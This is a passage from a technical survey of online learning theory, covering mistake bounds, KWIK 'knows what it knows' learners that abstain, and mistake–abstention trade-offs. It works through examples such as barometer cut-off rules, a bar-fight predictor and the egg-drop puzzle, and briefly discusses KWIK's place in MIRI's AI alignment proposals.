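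A mistake bound also requires the learner to find out when it was wrong. Under censored feedback, a doctor who wrongly withholds a drug never learns that it would have helped, so the doctor can't discard the mistaken rule and may repeat the error with every similar patient. The total number of errors then has no limit.

The assumption that the class contains the target is just as important. If it rains only between two cut-offs, the forecaster may eventually discard all 1,024 rules and have none left to follow. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class makes k mistakes, the optimal deterministic bound is about 2k plus a term that depends on k and d and grows more slowly than k. If the best rule fails once in every 1,000 rounds, this bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. After a million rounds, k is 1,000 and the learner may make 2,000 mistakes or more.

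Random errors in the labels do less damage. Ben-David and colleagues assume each label is wrong with probability at most γ, where γ < 1/2, and count the learner's mistakes against the true rule instead of the noisy labels. For N rules, some learner makes at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))) mistakes on average. With 1,024 rules and each label wrong with probability at most 1/4, the bound is about 52, however long the learner runs. For some other classes of rules, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

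Even when all the assumptions hold, the last mistake can come arbitrarily late. Littlestone pointed out that an adversary can repeat one input indefinitely before presenting inputs the learner can't yet label. The forecaster might see a reading of 1,023 on a million dry days and predict every one correctly. Those days eliminate only one rule, so the forecaster could still make nine mistakes. The learner's list of remaining rules is much better evidence of how many mistakes could follow than its record of correct predictions. With eight rules left, it can make at most three more mistakes, and with one left, it can make none.

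Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study the number of mistakes separately from the time of the last one. In their problem, a generator must output strings from an unknown language on a given list. Each round, an adversary reveals a new string from the language, but never says whether the generator's output was valid. Suppose there are two candidate languages with exactly a million strings in common. The adversary can reveal the shared strings first, and the generator can safely output shared strings that are still unseen. On round 1,000,001 none are left, so the generator has to guess, and the adversary can make the guess wrong. The generator makes only one mistake, but it comes after a million rounds without any.

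For a finite list of N languages, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes. It assigns each language a weight, scores each unseen string by the total weight of the languages that contain it, and outputs the string with the highest score. It then drops every language that doesn't contain the adversary's string and doubles the weight of each remaining language that doesn't contain the algorithm's output. The true language's weight doubles with every mistake, but the total weight never rises, so the algorithm can make at most log₂ N mistakes. The same algorithm achieves the best possible limit on the time of the last mistake. Such a limit can exist here because the adversary cannot repeat strings, which rules out the delay that Littlestone described.

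With an infinite list, the goals of making few mistakes and making the last one early can conflict. One version of the algorithm makes at most 30 mistakes if the true language is number 1,000 on the list. For some lists, however, any generator that matches the best earlier guarantees on the time of its last mistake must make about 1,000. To settle quickly on the early languages, it has to keep guessing that one of them is the true language, and each of those guesses is a mistake if the true language comes later. If every mistake is a catastrophe, 30 mistakes spread over a long time are preferable to 1,000 that end sooner, but the operator has to wait longer before the system is safe to leave alone.

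## Learners that must say "I don't know" instead of erring

Unlike a learner that has to predict on every round, a learner that may abstain can guarantee that it never makes a mistake, provided that its hypothesis class contains the true rule and someone supplies the correct answer after each abstention. The guarantee then limits the number of abstentions instead of mistakes.

### Reliable learning and the KWIK model

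Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, called a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" only when the truth is yes and "No" only when the truth is no, but may also answer "I don't know". A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable but worthless, so they also required that, with high probability, the program give this answer on at most a small fraction of inputs. In one of their examples, the program decides who counts as a taxpayer's dependant. It may answer "I don't know" about a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died, but it must not misclassify her.

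Their learner first studies random examples and then answers questions about inputs from the same distribution. Its limit on "I don't know" is a rate, which an adversary could break by presenting only the odd cases. In 2008, Li and colleagues proposed a stricter model for adversarial inputs, called "knows what it knows", or KWIK:

1. The learner knows the class of rules, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An adversary picks the true rule from the class.
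2. On each round, the adversary picks an input, and the learner either predicts a value or abstains.
3. Every prediction must be within ε of the correct value. A single prediction outside that range fails the whole run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. After an abstention, the learner sees the correct value or a noisy observation of it.
5. The number of abstentions must stay within a limit that depends on ε, δ and the class, but not on the length of the run.

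Because δ applies to the whole run, a learner with δ = 0.01 has at least a 99% chance of never making an inaccurate prediction, no matter how many rounds it runs. A low error rate per round does not guarantee this. If the observations contain no noise, δ can often be zero.

### Enumeration and the bar fight

The simplest KWIK learner, the enumeration algorithm, keeps a version space, which is the set of rules consistent with every answer seen so far. If all the remaining rules give the same answer for the current input, the learner predicts that answer, which must be right because the true rule is among them. Otherwise it abstains, sees the correct answer and discards every rule that was wrong. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules abstains at most N − 1 times.

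Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron is an instigator, who causes a fight on every visit unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner doesn't know which patrons these are. With four patrons, Ann, Bob, Cem and Dee, there are 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

On the first night, Ann and Bob come in. Four of the pairs imply a fight and eight do not, so the owner abstains. A fight breaks out, so the instigator must be Ann or Bob and the peacemaker must be Cem or Dee. The next night, Ann, Bob and Cem come in. The owner abstains again, sees no fight, and concludes that Cem is the peacemaker. When Ann, Cem and Dee come in on the third night, the owner can safely predict peace without knowing who the instigator is. The owner has to abstain a third time only when Cem stays away and exactly one of Ann and Bob comes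 in, and the outcome of that night reveals the instigator.

The owner therefore abstains at most three times, well within the limit of 11. With ten patrons there are 90 pairs, so the limit is 89. An owner who merely memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might have to abstain 1,024 times. The halving algorithm would never abstain and would make at most six mistakes.

### Numerical rules and noisy observations

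A KWIK learner can also handle infinitely many rules if they have enough structure. In another example from the same paper, an agent repeatedly crosses a small road network and wants to find the lowest-cost route. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of its three known features. The agent doesn't know the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13, and finds that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1.

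An ordinary regression could fit these observations with weights of 1, 1 and 1. It would then predict a cost of 14 for both the top and the bottom route, although the top route actually costs 12, and the agent would stay on the middle route forever.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine. The bottom route includes a road with features (0, 1, 1), which equal (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so the road must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The top route includes a road with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed roads can produce, so the learner abstains. Once it observes that this road costs 0, it can calculate all three weights. Each abstention is followed by an observation whose features can't be produced by combining the earlier ones. With d features, this can happen at most d times, so the learner abstains at most d times.

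When the learner abstains, the agent in this example tries the unknown road, provisionally treating its cost as zero. KWIK was meant for this kind of efficient exploration, which works well if a bad road only wastes time. If the road might end at a cliff, the agent needs another way to get the answer, such as asking a person. The KWIK guarantee covers the learner's predictions, but not what the agent does after the learner abstains.

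Noise slows learning. Suppose the learner must predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads, but sees only individual tosses. It abstains for a fixed number of tosses and from then on predicts the share of heads it saw. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses are enough for the prediction to be within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 1,060 tosses. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the number only to 2,902, but reducing ε to 0.01 instead raises it to about 26,500.

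Extra precision therefore requires many more abstentions than extra confidence does, which is a problem if the learner has to estimate the risk of a rare disaster. With ε at one in a million and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 trillion abstentions. This overstates the difficulty for rare events, because the formula has to work for coins of any bias. But even if the disaster never occurred, the learner would need about 4.6 million observations to be 99% confident that its probability was below one in a million.

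For weighted sums of d features, noise raises the limit on "I don't know" answers from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies this limit by 16. Li and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to adapt a noise-free KWIK learner to noise.

### Combining learners

Designers can combine simple KWIK learners to handle more complicated problems. If the inputs fall into separate groups, each group can have its own learner. For example, a delivery robot might need to know the probability of a blockage at each of 50 junctions. Each of the 50 coin learners gets a failure probability of δ/50, so that the chance of any failure is at most δ. The total number of abstentions is the sum of the learners' abstentions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each learner needs about 1,840 observations, or about 92,000 in total. Several efficient exploration algorithms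 in reinforcement learning estimate the effects of each action in each state this way.

If the designer isn't sure which of several classes contains the true rule, a union algorithm can run a learner for each class. It abstains if any learner abstains or if their predictions differ, and it drops every learner whose prediction was wrong. Suppose one class contains the rules "distance from x to an unknown point c", the other contains all straight lines, and inputs 2 and 8 have the values 2 and 4. After the algorithm abstains on both inputs, the distance learner has c = 4 and the line learner has a line with slope 1/3. For input 1, they predict 3 and 5/3, so the algorithm abstains again. It then receives the correct value, 3, and drops the line learner.

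With k learners, the number of abstentions is at most the sum of their individual limits plus k − 1, because disagreements can eliminate at most k − 1 learners. When observations are noisy, a single one can't show which learner is wrong, so the algorithm adds up each learner's squared errors over the rounds where they disagree until one total is clearly larger. This adds on the order of (k/ε²) · ln(k/δ) abstentions.

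### The exponential price of never erring

A noise-free KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same limit if it guesses whenever it would have abstained. Converting in the other direction can raise the limit enormously. On the 1,024 barometer rules, halving makes at most 10 mistakes, but enumeration may abstain 1,023 times. The adversary can force this by presenting the readings 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each rainy day eliminates only one cut-off.

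Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a starker example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Exactly one of the 2^n strings of n bits is special, and the learner has to say whether each string it sees is the special one. As with the rules that each predict rain at only one reading, a learner that always predicts "not special" makes at most one mistake. A learner that must never err has to abstain on every new string until it finds the special one or only one candidate remains, which can take 2^n − 1 abstentions, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

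*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for certainty "excessively strong" because of this class. That complaint is fair if mistakes do little harm. But if the special string triggers a disaster, the learner must either allow one disaster or ask a million questions, and some designers would choose the questions. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because learning that a string is ordinary rules out only that one candidate.

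The gap also appears for conjunctions, rules that require several conditions at once. Suppose a machine with n switches is safe to start only if certain switches are in certain positions. A mistake-bound learner can predict "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain. Its first mistake reveals one safe setting, and each later mistake shows that at least one more switch doesn't matter, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Each mistake is a refusal to start a safe machine, which may be harmless.

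According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need about 2^(n/2) abstentions for the same problem. Suppose the switches are grouped into pairs, the learner sees only settings with exactly one switch on in each pair, and every setting so far has been unsafe. A new setting could still be safe, because the rule might require exactly the switches that are on in it, and every other setting in the group has at least one of those off. It could also be unsafe, for instance if the rule requires both switches of some pair to be on. The learner therefore has to abstain on all 2^(n/2) settings. With 40 switches, that is more than a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes for a learner that is allowed to err.

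### What breaks the guarantee

A KWIK learner can be confidently wrong if the true rule is outside its class. Suppose it rains only at barometer readings from 300 to 700, which no single cut-off can describe. After a rainy day at 650, every remaining rule predicts rain at all lower readings, so the learner confidently predicts rain at 200 and is wrong. It sees the correct answer only after abstaining, so it never discovers the error and repeats it on every reading below 300.

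With yes-or-no rules, the enumeration algorithm can't detect the problem by running out of rules. It asks only when the remaining rules disagree, so at least one of them fits whichever answer it gets. The KWIK definition makes this worse by limiting abstentions even when the true rule is outside the class, so the learner must eventually stop asking, even if it has learned nothing true.

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxed the assumption, requiring only that some rule in the class come close to the truth, and found that learning can then become substantially slower, even on simple problems. The learner also has to know how close the best rule comes (*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, 2021). A designer who doesn't know which rules are true may not be able to supply that number.

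A single wrong label can do similar damage. If a witness mistakes a loud argument for a fight, the bar owner may permanently discard the true pair, and the remaining pairs may then all agree on a wrong prediction. Averaging over many observations solves this when the errors are random and cancel out, but not when the person supplying the labels always misjudges the same kind of input.

Finally, the learner needs an answer after each abstention. Without one, enumeration eliminates nothing and abstains every time the same input returns, so it can abstain without limit. KWIK therefore suits a program that passes a difficult scan to a radiologist, who can say what it shows, but not a learner with censored feedback, such as the doctor who withholds a drug.

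### A Bayesian version

Enumeration works only when observations can contradict a rule outright. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a KWIK learner for models that only give probabilities. The learner starts with K models, one of which is true, and gives each a weight of 1/K. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and predicts with the weighted average of the models' predictions.

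The true model is unknown, so the learner calculates the largest distance between this average and any model that is still plausible. A model stops being plausible once the probability it gave to the whole record falls below δ times the probability the average gave. The probability that the true model ever fails this test is at most δ. If the largest distance is at most ε, the learner predicts, and otherwise it abstains.

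The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, which sums (√p − √q)² over the possible outcomes, where p and q are the two probabilities of an outcome. Suppose two equally weighted models give a 50% and a 90% chance that an alarm will sound. Their average is 70%, and the larger of their distances from it is 0.066, so a learner with a threshold of ε = 0.01 abstains. If the models give 50% and 54% in another round, both distances are about 0.0004, and the learner predicts 52% even though it hasn't determined which model is true.

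Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distances add up to at most the order of K · ln(K/δ) over an endless run. Each abstention adds more than ε to this total, so the learner abstains at most on the order of (K/ε) · ln(K/δ) times. Because the distance is squared, keeping the predicted probabilities within ε of the truth takes a number of abstentions proportional to 1/ε², as with the coin.

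The limit grows slightly faster than the number of models, whereas the mistake bound for halving grows only with the logarithm of that number. The worst case occurs when only one model at a time differs from the average, much as only one string at a time could be ruled out in the special-string problem. The learner handles noise well, but its guarantee holds only if the true model is among the K models.

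### KWIK in proposals for AI alignment

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered KWIK as a starting point for making advanced AI systems safe. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of such systems. They wanted guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Conformal prediction can produce sets of answers that contain the right one about 95% of the time, but they considered this insufficient because even a single error could be highly undesirable.

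One of their research problems, inductive ambiguity identification, is to make a system notice when its training data fit several interpretations and ask a person which is right. They illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to classify the photographs by brightness. A KWIK learner that considered both "tank type" and "brightness" as possible rules would abstain on a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, and a person's answer would eliminate the wrong rule.

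The example works because someone put both rules into the class. If the learner considered only brightness, it would misclassify the photograph instead of saying "I don't know." Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on the class containing a correct rule. They also noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and weighted sums of a few features. If no weighted sum is exactly right, the number of labels a person must provide may grow exponentially with the number of features.

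The entry *inductive ambiguity* also questions whether noticing an ambiguity is the same problem as requesting labels. Someone who saw the tank photographs might immediately ask whether the categories were meant to be tank types or kinds of weather. A KWIK learner discovers the ambiguity only when it receives a photograph on which its remaining hypotheses disagree, and then it asks only for that photograph's label.

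MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes an attempt to weaken the assumption of a correct rule. The learner starts with probabilities Q over the possible rules, which may be far from the probabilities P that it ought to have. The weaker assumption, called a grain of truth, is that Q gives every rule at least 1/k of its probability under P. With k = 100, a rule with a probability of 20% under P must get at least 0.2% under Q. Early results suggested that a learner could then perform well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings, including online prediction with labels.

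Other researchers have relaxed KWIK. Sayedi and colleagues allow a fixed number of mistakes, which can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, combines KWIK with mistake-bound learning for agents that learn partly from a teacher's demonstrations.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which an error has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. It also drops the assumption that some rule is perfect, and limits regret instead of mistakes. If errors have finite loss, however, the learner no longer has to avoid them altogether. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* instead gives up the finite limit on abstentions. The learner can then keep abstaining on inputs that more experience would not make clear, but someone has to remain available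 to deal with them.

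## Allowing a few errors to save many abstentions

A learner that must never err may have to abstain almost as many times as there are rules in its class. Sayedi and colleagues showed that it can avoid most of those abstentions if it may make even one mistake. In their model, the class contains the true rule, and the learner may make at most k mistakes in total. It sees the correct label after every round, whether or not it abstained. They proved that (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are then enough for a class of N rules.

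### One mistake and two eggs

Suppose the learner has a million rules and may make one mistake. When an input arrives, it counts how many of the remaining rules give each label. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner predicts the majority's label. A wrong prediction leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, and the learner can finish by enumeration, abstaining fewer than 1,000 times. If the minority has 1,000 rules or more, the learner abstains, and the correct label eliminates at least 1,000 rules. The learner can abstain for this reason at most 1,000 times, so it abstains at most 2,000 times in all.

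The learner can do better by lowering the threshold as the rules run out. Sayedi and colleagues get the improved figure, about √(2N), from a puzzle about dropping eggs. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) discusses a version in which someone has two identical eggs and wants to find out from which floors of a 36-storey building an egg can fall without breaking. Only an unbroken egg can be reused, and surviving a drop does not weaken it. The aim is to minimize the number of drops needed in the worst case.

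With one egg, the only safe method is to start at floor 1 and go up one floor at a time. With two, the best first drop is from floor 8. If the egg breaks, the other egg can test floors 1 to 7 in order, for at most eight drops in total. If it survives, the next drop is from floor 15, because if the egg breaks there, the six remaining drops are enough to test floors 9 to 14. The later drops are from floors 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36. The steps shrink from 8 floors to 1 and add up to 36, so eight drops are always enough. In general, t drops cover t(t + 1)/2 floors, so N floors take about √(2N) drops.

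The puzzle has 37 possible answers, because the egg may survive even floor 36. Suppose a learner has 37 cut-off rules and one allowed mistake. An adversary can start with an input that splits the rules into 8 and 29, just as the drop from floor 8 splits the answers. If the learner follows the majority and is wrong, 8 rules remain and no more mistakes are allowed, so the adversary can force seven abstentions. If the learner abstains, the adversary can keep the 29 rules, which are enough to force seven more abstentions or mistakes. Either way, abstentions and mistakes total eight. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg, and the last egg corresponds to the stage when no more mistakes are allowed, so a learner with k allowed mistakes is like a person with k + 1 eggs.

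With k + 1 eggs and t drops, Boardman's formula gives C(t,1) + C(t,2) + … + C(t,k+1) floors, where C(t,j) is the number of ways to choose j of the t drops. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, prove that an adversary needs this sum plus one cut-off rules to force t mistakes and abstentions. No class of the same size is harder than these rules.

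| Mistakes allowed (k) | General limit on abstentions, (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) | Exact worst case for cut-offs, mistakes plus abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |

Allowing one mistake instead of none lowers the worst case by 998,586 rounds. Allowing a second lowers it by another 1,232, and the next three lower it by only 50 each on average. If 19 mistakes are allowed, the learner can use halving and never abstain.

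For larger k, the algorithm lowers its threshold for abstaining after each mistake. With a million rules and two allowed mistakes, it starts by abstaining only when the minority has more than 10,000 rules, which can happen at most 100 times. The first mistake leaves at most 10,000 rules, and the threshold drops to 100. The second leaves at most 100 rules, which the algorithm handles by enumeration.

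### Warning signs

Counting rules quickly becomes impractical. If danger means that at least one of certain warning signs is present, and there are 1,000 possible signs, the class contains 2^1000 rules. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for this class, which sorts the signs into relevant, irrelevant and undecided:

1. If a relevant sign is present, predict danger. If every sign present is irrelevant, predict safety.
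2. Otherwise, count the undecided signs that are present. If there is only one, abstain, and use the correct label to decide whether that sign is relevant.
3. If there are two or more, predict danger. If that is wrong, they are all irrelevant.

The learner determines at least two signs from each mistake and one from each abstention. With n signs, it therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. For 1,000 signs, a learner that makes 100 mistakes abstains at most 800 times, while a learner that always predicts can make up to 1,000 mistakes.

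All the algorithm's mistakes are false alarms, which may do little harm. But the same mathematics describes a reactor that is safe to run if at least one pump from a certain set is working. In that case, the algorithm would predict "safe" whenever two or more undecided pumps are on, and every mistake would be an accident.

A more elaborate algorithm also abstains when exactly two undecided signs are present and nothing else determines the answer. If the input turns out to be dangerous, the algorithm records that at least one of the pair is relevant. This lowers the maximum number of mistakes to n/3, with at most 3n/2 − 3M abstentions.

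*Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) gives an algorithm that, for any fixed fraction ε, makes at most εn mistakes while its abstentions grow only in proportion to n, although the constant of proportionality rises extremely fast as ε shrinks. The paper also proves that if a learner's mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n, its abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. A learner limited to five mistakes must therefore abstain impractically often when n is large. With n = 1,000 signs, the general formula for five mistakes allows about 10^51 abstentions.

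### The fewest abstentions for a given budget

Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension gives the exact trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for every class. An extended tree is a Littlestone mistake tree that also specifies, for each input, which label the adversary reveals if the learner abstains. The extended dimension for a budget of k mistakes is the largest m for which the adversary can use some tree to force at least m mistakes and abstentions in total from any learner that stays within the budget.

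Their optimal algorithm calculates, when the remaining rules disagree and it is still allowed mistakes, how many more mistakes and abstentions an adversary could force after a wrong prediction of either label, and after an abstention. It then chooses the answer with the lowest number.

Suppose the learner has the 37 cut-offs and one allowed mistake, and an input splits the rules into 7 and 30. If it follows the majority and is wrong, the 7 remaining rules can lead to six abstentions. If it abstains, 30 rules could remain, leading to seven more abstentions or mistakes, so it predicts. If the split is 9 and 28, a wrong prediction could lead to eight abstentions, while abstaining leads to at most six more abstentions or mistakes, so it abstains.

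The dimension also covers infinite classes, where allowing more mistakes sometimes doesn't reduce abstentions until the budget is large enough. Suppose an inspector faces an unlimited number of packages and knows that at most three are dangerous. With a budget of two mistakes, the inspector may have to abstain forever. An adversary can make the first two packages that the inspector predicts are harmless dangerous, and every new package after that could be the third dangerous one. With a budget of three, the inspector can predict "harmless" for every new package and never abstain. Yu and Blanchard find more gradual trade-offs for some infinite classes when the ordinary inputs are random.

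In the package example, the true rule can also lie slightly outside the class. The inspector's only rule is "all packages are harmless", and the true rule differs from it on up to l inputs, here three. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that an error budget below l can then require unlimited abstentions, even if the learner randomises. For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the budget must be at least l + d to avoid this.

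If the learner is allowed k mistakes and there are at most l exceptions, with k at least l, it can learn a finite class of N rules with at most e · (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1−l)) mistakes and abstentions combined, where e is about 2.718. For a million rules and up to two exceptions, the bound is about 8.2 million with two allowed mistakes, 10,900 with three and 516 with five. In effect, the learner has to set aside one allowed mistake for each possible exception.

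If the number of exceptions has no fixed limit, both errors and abstentions can grow without bound. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* studies this case when the learner sees the true label only if it abstains. The rules may also abstain, and the learner is compared with the rule that abstains least often among those that never err. When the rules with no observed errors disagree, the learner abstains with a small probability p and otherwise follows one of those that give a label.

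The random abstentions serve as spot checks. Over a million rounds, abstaining with probability p = 1/1,000 adds about 1,000 abstentions, but a faulty rule may make on the order of 1,000 mistakes before a check exposes it. With p = 1/100, those figures become 10,000 and 100. More generally, over T rounds, the learner can limit its mistakes to the order of T^μ by accepting about T^(1−μ) extra abstentions, for any μ between 0 and 1. The paper proves that no learner can improve on these growth rates.

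### One price for each abstention

A designer can also assign a penalty of c to each abstention and 1 to each mistake, and have the learner minimise the total. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) does this for a learner that follows one of K experts, each of which can predict or abstain. The learner doesn't see the label when it abstains. Its regret over T rounds is at most √(2(c² + 1) · T · ln K), which is about 374 for 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.1.

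In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) prove a bound that doesn't grow with the horizon. They assume that the learner always sees the label, that its N experts never abstain, and that c is below 1/2. The learner gives more weight to experts with fewer mistakes. If a share p of the weight favours the more popular label, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise predicts that label.

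Suppose 70% of the weight is on rain and c = 0.4. The learner abstains with probability 0.6 and predicts rain with probability 0.4. Its expected loss is 0.24 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, while following an expert chosen at random by weight would lose 0.3 or 0.7. The learner saves 0.06 either way. These savings are largest when the experts are most divided, and they offset the loss from having to find the best expert. For any number of rounds, the regret is at most ln N / (2(1 − 2c)), or about 17 for 1,000 experts. Without abstention, the bound is 186 for 10,000 rounds and 1,858 for a million.

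That is a strong bound on regret, but it doesn't keep the number of catastrophic errors small. If the best expert makes 300 mistakes, the learner's expected loss may reach 317, and the guarantee allows all of that loss to come from mistakes.

When mistakes are penalised heavily, the option to abstain helps with some classes much more than others. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) analyses tests of language models that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores 10 points less than a correct one, while an abstention scores 1 point less. For yes-or-no rules learned from random examples, Jiang proves that the option to abstain gives no advantage up to t = 1/2. Above that, it can cancel most of the extra penalty for cut-off rules. For intervals, it lowers the expected loss by only a constant factor once there are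 enough examples, however severe the penalty.

Designers may also be unable to say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses an alternative that answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a target. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) instead caps the share of abstentions, which suits a hospital whose specialists can review only a limited number of scans a day. Both approaches limit a rate rather than the total number of errors or abstentions.

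### When a price and a budget disagree

For the million cut-off rules, the weight given to a mistake relative to an abstention only determines how many mistakes to allow. If a mistake counts as much as 1,000 abstentions, allowing two mistakes gives the lowest worst-case total. At 10,000 abstentions per mistake, allowing one is best, and allowing none becomes best only above about 999,000.

The advice differs when the risk of error never goes away. Suppose a program reads medical scans, each of its predictions has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake is as bad as 20 abstentions. On average, a prediction does as much harm as 0.4 abstentions, so a learner that minimises total expected harm predicts every time. Over 1,000 scans, it can expect to make 20 mistakes. A learner allowed only one mistake can't do this, because after 100 predictions it would have a 60% chance of having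 made at least two.

A mistake budget can also lead the learner to take more risk than a fixed penalty per mistake would. Suppose the last scan of the run has a 30% chance of being misread, and the learner hasn't used its one allowed mistake. If each mistake counts as much as 20 abstentions, predicting has an expected penalty of 6 abstentions, so the learner does better to abstain. Under the budget, a mistake on this scan has no penalty, so a learner that only wants to avoid abstentions predicts.

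### Budgeting one catastrophe

Allowing one catastrophic error makes sense only if someone survives to use what it reveals. A single irreplaceable spacecraft would be lost at its first such error, so it can't benefit from fewer abstentions afterward. If the victims are patients, later patients benefit from an error that harmed someone else, so comparing the number of errors with the number of abstentions can't justify the error on its own.

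The error budget also has to cover the whole system. If 1,000 hospitals each run their own learner with a budget of one error, they could cause 1,000 catastrophes. If the same true rule applies to all of them and they handle their cases one at a time with a shared version space, they can share a budget of one. This limit holds only if they detect every mistake, because an undetected mistake isn't subtracted from the budget.

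A learner may avoid many abstentions only by accepting a disaster. In the special-string problem, for example, the one allowed mistake is the disaster. The algorithms that count rules have a similar weakness, since they follow the majority even when the few rules that disagree predict danger.

Whether errors or abstentions should have the tighter limit depends on which do more harm. Walsh and colleagues use the combined model for an agent with a teacher. When the agent's model outputs "I don't know", the agent tries the action itself, and the teacher gives a demonstration only when the agent underestimates what it could achieve. The researchers treat demonstrations as scarce, so they minimise the number of demonstrations and only bound the amount of exploration. These priorities suit stacking blocks, one of their test problems, but not tasks where a trial could be fatal.

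## Abstaining on strange inputs mixed into an ordinary stream

The worst-case trade-offs for finite classes assume that an adversary picks every input. Real streams are usually milder. For example, most of a hospital's scans resemble earlier ones, and only a few are strange or malicious. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model of such mixed streams. In this model, a learner can keep both its mistakes and its needless abstentions low, even for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

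### The adversarial-injection model

Before the first round, an adversary picks a probability distribution for the ordinary inputs and a true rule from the learner's class. Each round then has three steps:

1. The adversary either injects an input of its own choice or lets nature draw an ordinary one at random.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and predicts a label or abstains.
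3. The learner sees the correct label. The adversary can choose misleading inputs, but it can't falsify labels.

A wrong prediction on any round counts as a mistake. An abstention counts against the learner only if the input was ordinary, in which case it is a wrongful abstention. The adversary may inject any number of inputs.

Goel and colleagues have in mind a doctor whose patient may have a disease the doctor doesn't know, or a car that meets an unknown road sign and hands control to the driver. In both cases, someone has to deal with the abstention, yet the model doesn't limit abstentions on injected inputs. An attacker could overwhelm a hospital's radiologists with a million strange scans without worsening the learner's score. Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which abstaining does no harm. A processor can guess which branch of a program comes next and start on it early. If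 it declines to guess on a malicious program, it waits, as a processor that never guesses would.

### Why a finite VC dimension is now enough

The midpoint attack on cut-off rules fails in this model if the learner uses enumeration, predicting only when all the remaining rules agree. The learner never errs, and it abstains on every injected midpoint without penalty. Each answer narrows the gap where the cut-off can lie, so the attack helps the learner.

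An ordinary input can land in the gap only if it is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier ordinary input on its side. Among the first n ordinary inputs, at most two are the closest on their side. Because the inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest is one of these is at most 2/n. Adding these chances over T rounds gives an expected total of at most about 2 · ln T wrongful abstentions, or about 28 in a million rounds. The learner makes no mistakes and doesn't need to know the distribution.

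This strategy fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose the dangerous readings form a single interval. As in the special-string problem, a learner that must never err has to abstain on every new reading until one turns out to be dangerous. A learner that may err once can predict "safe" between two safe readings and "danger" between two dangerous ones, and abstain elsewhere. Its wrongful abstentions grow only with the logarithm of T. But its one possible mistake is to call the first dangerous reading safe, so it is a poor choice if that reading is fatal.

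Running the halving algorithm on a finite list of rules may not work for general classes, even if one rule on the list matches the true rule on almost all ordinary inputs. That rule may be wrong on injected inputs, and halving would then discard it.

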